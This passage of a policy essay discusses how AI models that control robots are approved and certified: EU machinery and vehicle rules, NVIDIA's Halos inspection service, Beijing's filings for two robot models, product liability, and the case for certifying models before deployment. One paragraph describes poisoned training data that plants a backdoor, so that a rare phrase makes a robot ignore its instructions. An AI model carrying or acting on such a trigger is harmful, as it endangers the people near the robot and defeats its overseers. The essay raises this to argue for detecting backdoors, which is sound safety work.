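| Calculation of whole-body motion | At most 20 milliseconds per cycle |
| Control of individual joints | At most 1 millisecond per cycle (recommended) |
| Success in grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% |
| Speed near people | At most 0.5 m/s (recommended) |

The speed limit doesn't guarantee that a humanoid can stop safely. The one in the earlier example had to be moving slower than about 0.4 m/s to stop without taking another step.

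### Approval of automated vehicles

The Machinery Regulation excludes motor vehicles and the parts designed for them, which have their own approval rules. Under UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, the authority approves a *vehicle type* with regard to its lane-keeping system. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles set requirements for the driving system, but authorities still approve it as part of a vehicle type. A supplier therefore can't reuse an approval for one manufacturer's car in another's van, even if the supplier holds a certificate under ISO 26262.

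EU vehicle law allows authorities to approve some parts separately. An authority can approve a *component* independently of any vehicle, but it can approve a *separate technical unit* only in relation to one or more specified vehicle types. The second category would suit a robot controller. An authority could approve a controller for three named robot bodies and extend the approval to a fourth when someone produced evidence for it. The Machinery Regulation has no equivalent of the separate technical unit.

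### NVIDIA's inspection service

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June, combining a robot computer, sensor connections, safety software and an inspection lab. The computer has a physically separate section for safety functions, with its own power and clock, and one version of the software keeps AI programs apart from safety-critical ones. These separations could give an integrator much of the evidence about partitioning that a modular safety argument needs.

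The lab holds accreditation as an inspection body for AI and functional safety in vehicles and robots. NVIDIA describes the process in four steps:

1. A robot maker asks the lab to inspect its product.
2. NVIDIA's experts check whether the maker has correctly integrated the requirements of Halos for safety, AI safety and cybersecurity.
3. The lab issues an inspection certificate and a report.
4. The maker takes these to an outside agency, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides on the final certification of the system.

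A pass therefore means that the maker has integrated these requirements correctly, not that the robot is safe in a particular warehouse or that its controller would be safe in another body. NVIDIA has already had its computer module and safety software assessed, so robot makers needn't repeat that work, but they still have to show that their own applications are safe. The outside agency's independence matters because NVIDIA is inspecting the use of its own products.

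In one of the company's examples, an autonomous forklift keeps stopping inside a trailer because its sensors mistake the walls for obstacles. Cameras in the building monitor the loading area. If they show no people there while the forklift is inside the trailer, separate safety software switches off the forklift's own protective system. The software switches it back on when someone enters the area or the camera images become unreliable. TÜV Rheinland has inspected this safety concept.

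As the example shows, an installation can invalidate an assumption behind an earlier approval. Whoever assessed the forklift may have assumed its protective system would always be on, but its safety in the trailer now depends partly on the warehouse's cameras. If someone stacks pallets in front of a camera, the forklift's manufacturer may never find out.

### Two robot models approved in Beijing

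Four days after NVIDIA's announcement, the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center completed regulatory filings for two AI models, Pelican-VL and WoW. The city's internet regulator handled the filings under China's rules for generative AI services, and the centre plans to sell access to its models to companies, researchers and developers, according to 证券时报's *全国首个 慧思开物双模型合规备案落地*. The regulator therefore cleared models meant for robots before knowing every machine customers would put them in.

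Pelican-VL interprets what a robot sees and supports its planning. WoW predicts physical events such as collisions, so that the robot can simulate an action before performing it. Neither model moves a robot by itself. In the centre's design, the movements are carried out by separate software, which the centre compares to the cerebellum.

*斩获三项全国首个！北京人形慧思开物双模型完成备案，补齐具身智能商业化短板* (程, 2026), a favourable trade report, gives the most detailed account of the review. It lists tests of data compliance, recognition, spatial understanding, stability of reasoning, content safety and the limits of the models' abilities, with examples from robot applications. *Beijing Humanoid Robot Center Secures Regulatory First with Dual Foundational AI Approvals* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports more than 100,000 simulated test cases covering homes, factories and elderly care. The two Chinese reports don't mention that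 figure. None of the three describes a test of force, stopping distance or falls, or says that the clearance is limited to a particular robot.

The national standard that supports such filings, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), also concentrates on content. It requires at least 90% of a model's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed risks, and it bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". It was not written to measure how often a model gives a robot dangerous commands. A chatbot user can ignore a bad answer, but a 10% rate of dangerous commands would be intolerable in a robot.

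ChinaTechNews calls the filings licences and presents them as a way to speed up the commercial use of robots. The filings provide outside scrutiny of a model's data and outputs, which European law may not require for an ordinary robot controller. But they are weak evidence of physical safety, and a buyer would still need tests of the complete robot.

### Who pays when a robot injures someone

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and allows injured people to claim compensation without proving negligence. If a defective component makes a machine defective, the manufacturers of both the component and the machine are liable. A company that sells an AI model for controlling robots can therefore be liable even if the Machinery Regulation gives it no duties.

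If both companies are liable, an injured patient can claim the full amount from either, and the company that pays can try to recover a share from the other. A supplier's terms may say that safe use is the customer's responsibility, or forbid use in hospitals, but they can't take away the patient's claim because the patient never agreed to them. The terms could still affect how the companies divide the cost.

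A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the machine around it. The list of assumptions may therefore decide who bears the loss. Suppose the hospital base hits a patient. No court has settled such a case under the new rules, but the likely positions are:

| Cause | Model supplier | Base maker |
|---|---|---|
| The manual requires braking at 2 m/s², and the base manages only 1 | Can blame the design of the base | Liable |
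| The supplier knew that the model fails with a low camera and left this out of the manual | Liable for a defective component | Liable to the patient, with a strong claim against the supplier |
| Neither company knew that camera height mattered | Probably liable | Liable to the patient, and may share the cost |
| The supplier's update made the model brake later | Liable if it controlled the update | Also liable if it had authorised the update |

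In the third case, both companies might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. Member states can restrict this defence, which depends on the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time, not on what a particular company knew. It would be hard to use for camera height, because changing the camera nearly halved a policy's success rate in published experiments.

A manual can also fail to reach the people who need it. If the supplier warns the base maker about wet floors but the maker doesn't tell the hospital, the base has inadequate instructions, and the maker will find it hard to blame the supplier. If the supplier withholds the manual from the maker, the supplier weakens its own defence, because the maker couldn't design the base around the model's limits.

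Some safety documents are confidential. NVIDIA, for example, provides its note on using the Halos computer and software for safety only under a non-disclosure agreement. Under the Directive, once an injured person has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The supplier therefore has an interest in keeping records of training and testing, even where the approval rules don't require it.

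A certificate doesn't prevent a claim, because following every safety rule doesn't prove that a product had no defect. If the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the injury, the court presumes a defect. The Directive covers only certain losses, such as injury and damage to private property. If the base breaks the hospital's own equipment, the hospital has to rely on its contract or on national law.

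### Whether to certify models before deployment

Supporters of certifying robot models before deployment can argue that a fault in one widely sold model could appear in thousands of robots, and that few robot makers could examine the model's training data. Perlo and colleagues call for mandatory testing and certification, under which that examination would take place before anyone is injured. 程 adds the commercial argument that many robot systems had been unable to leave the laboratory because no one had assessed models of this kind.

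Some faults are also much easier to find in the model than in the machine. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that a rare phrase makes a robot ignore its instructions. If the phrase comes up once in a million runs, it almost certainly didn't come up in the base maker's 3,000 clean runs. An assessor with access to the training records might find the tampering. China's generative-AI standard requires developers to check regularly for such *backdoors*.

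Opponents reply that nobody can judge how a robot moves without the robot. Reichwein holds that qualification doesn't transfer between machines. Peggy Johnson, who runs humanoid maker Agility Robotics, says that safety has to be "validated across the entire system" (eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans*). Erikk Cass of iMerit, whom Koetsier quotes, goes further, arguing that safety depends on the rare, messy situations a robot meets in use, and that a company earns trust by showing how it learns from each failure. His firm supplies data for training AI, so it could benefit from this view, but the tests on new bodies support his doubts about polished demonstrations.

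Opponents can also point to the delay. If a developer releases a new model every two months and each review takes three, the certified version will always be out of date. Robot makers might then keep using an older model with known faults while they wait for a newer one to be certified.

The model should be examined even though, as opponents rightly say, a model certificate can't replace tests of the whole machine. Examining the model wouldn't reveal, for example, that one customer's robot base has weak brakes. Examination is especially important where the law lets the robot maker assess its own machine. A mandatory review of the model could be limited to what an assessor can check without the robot, such as training data, backdoors, known failures and the completeness of the safety manual. Small updates could get a shorter review.

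Agility already combines the two kinds of assessment voluntarily. It is having NVIDIA's lab inspect the safety software, AI components and cybersecurity of its humanoid, Digit, before it seeks final certification from an outside agency.
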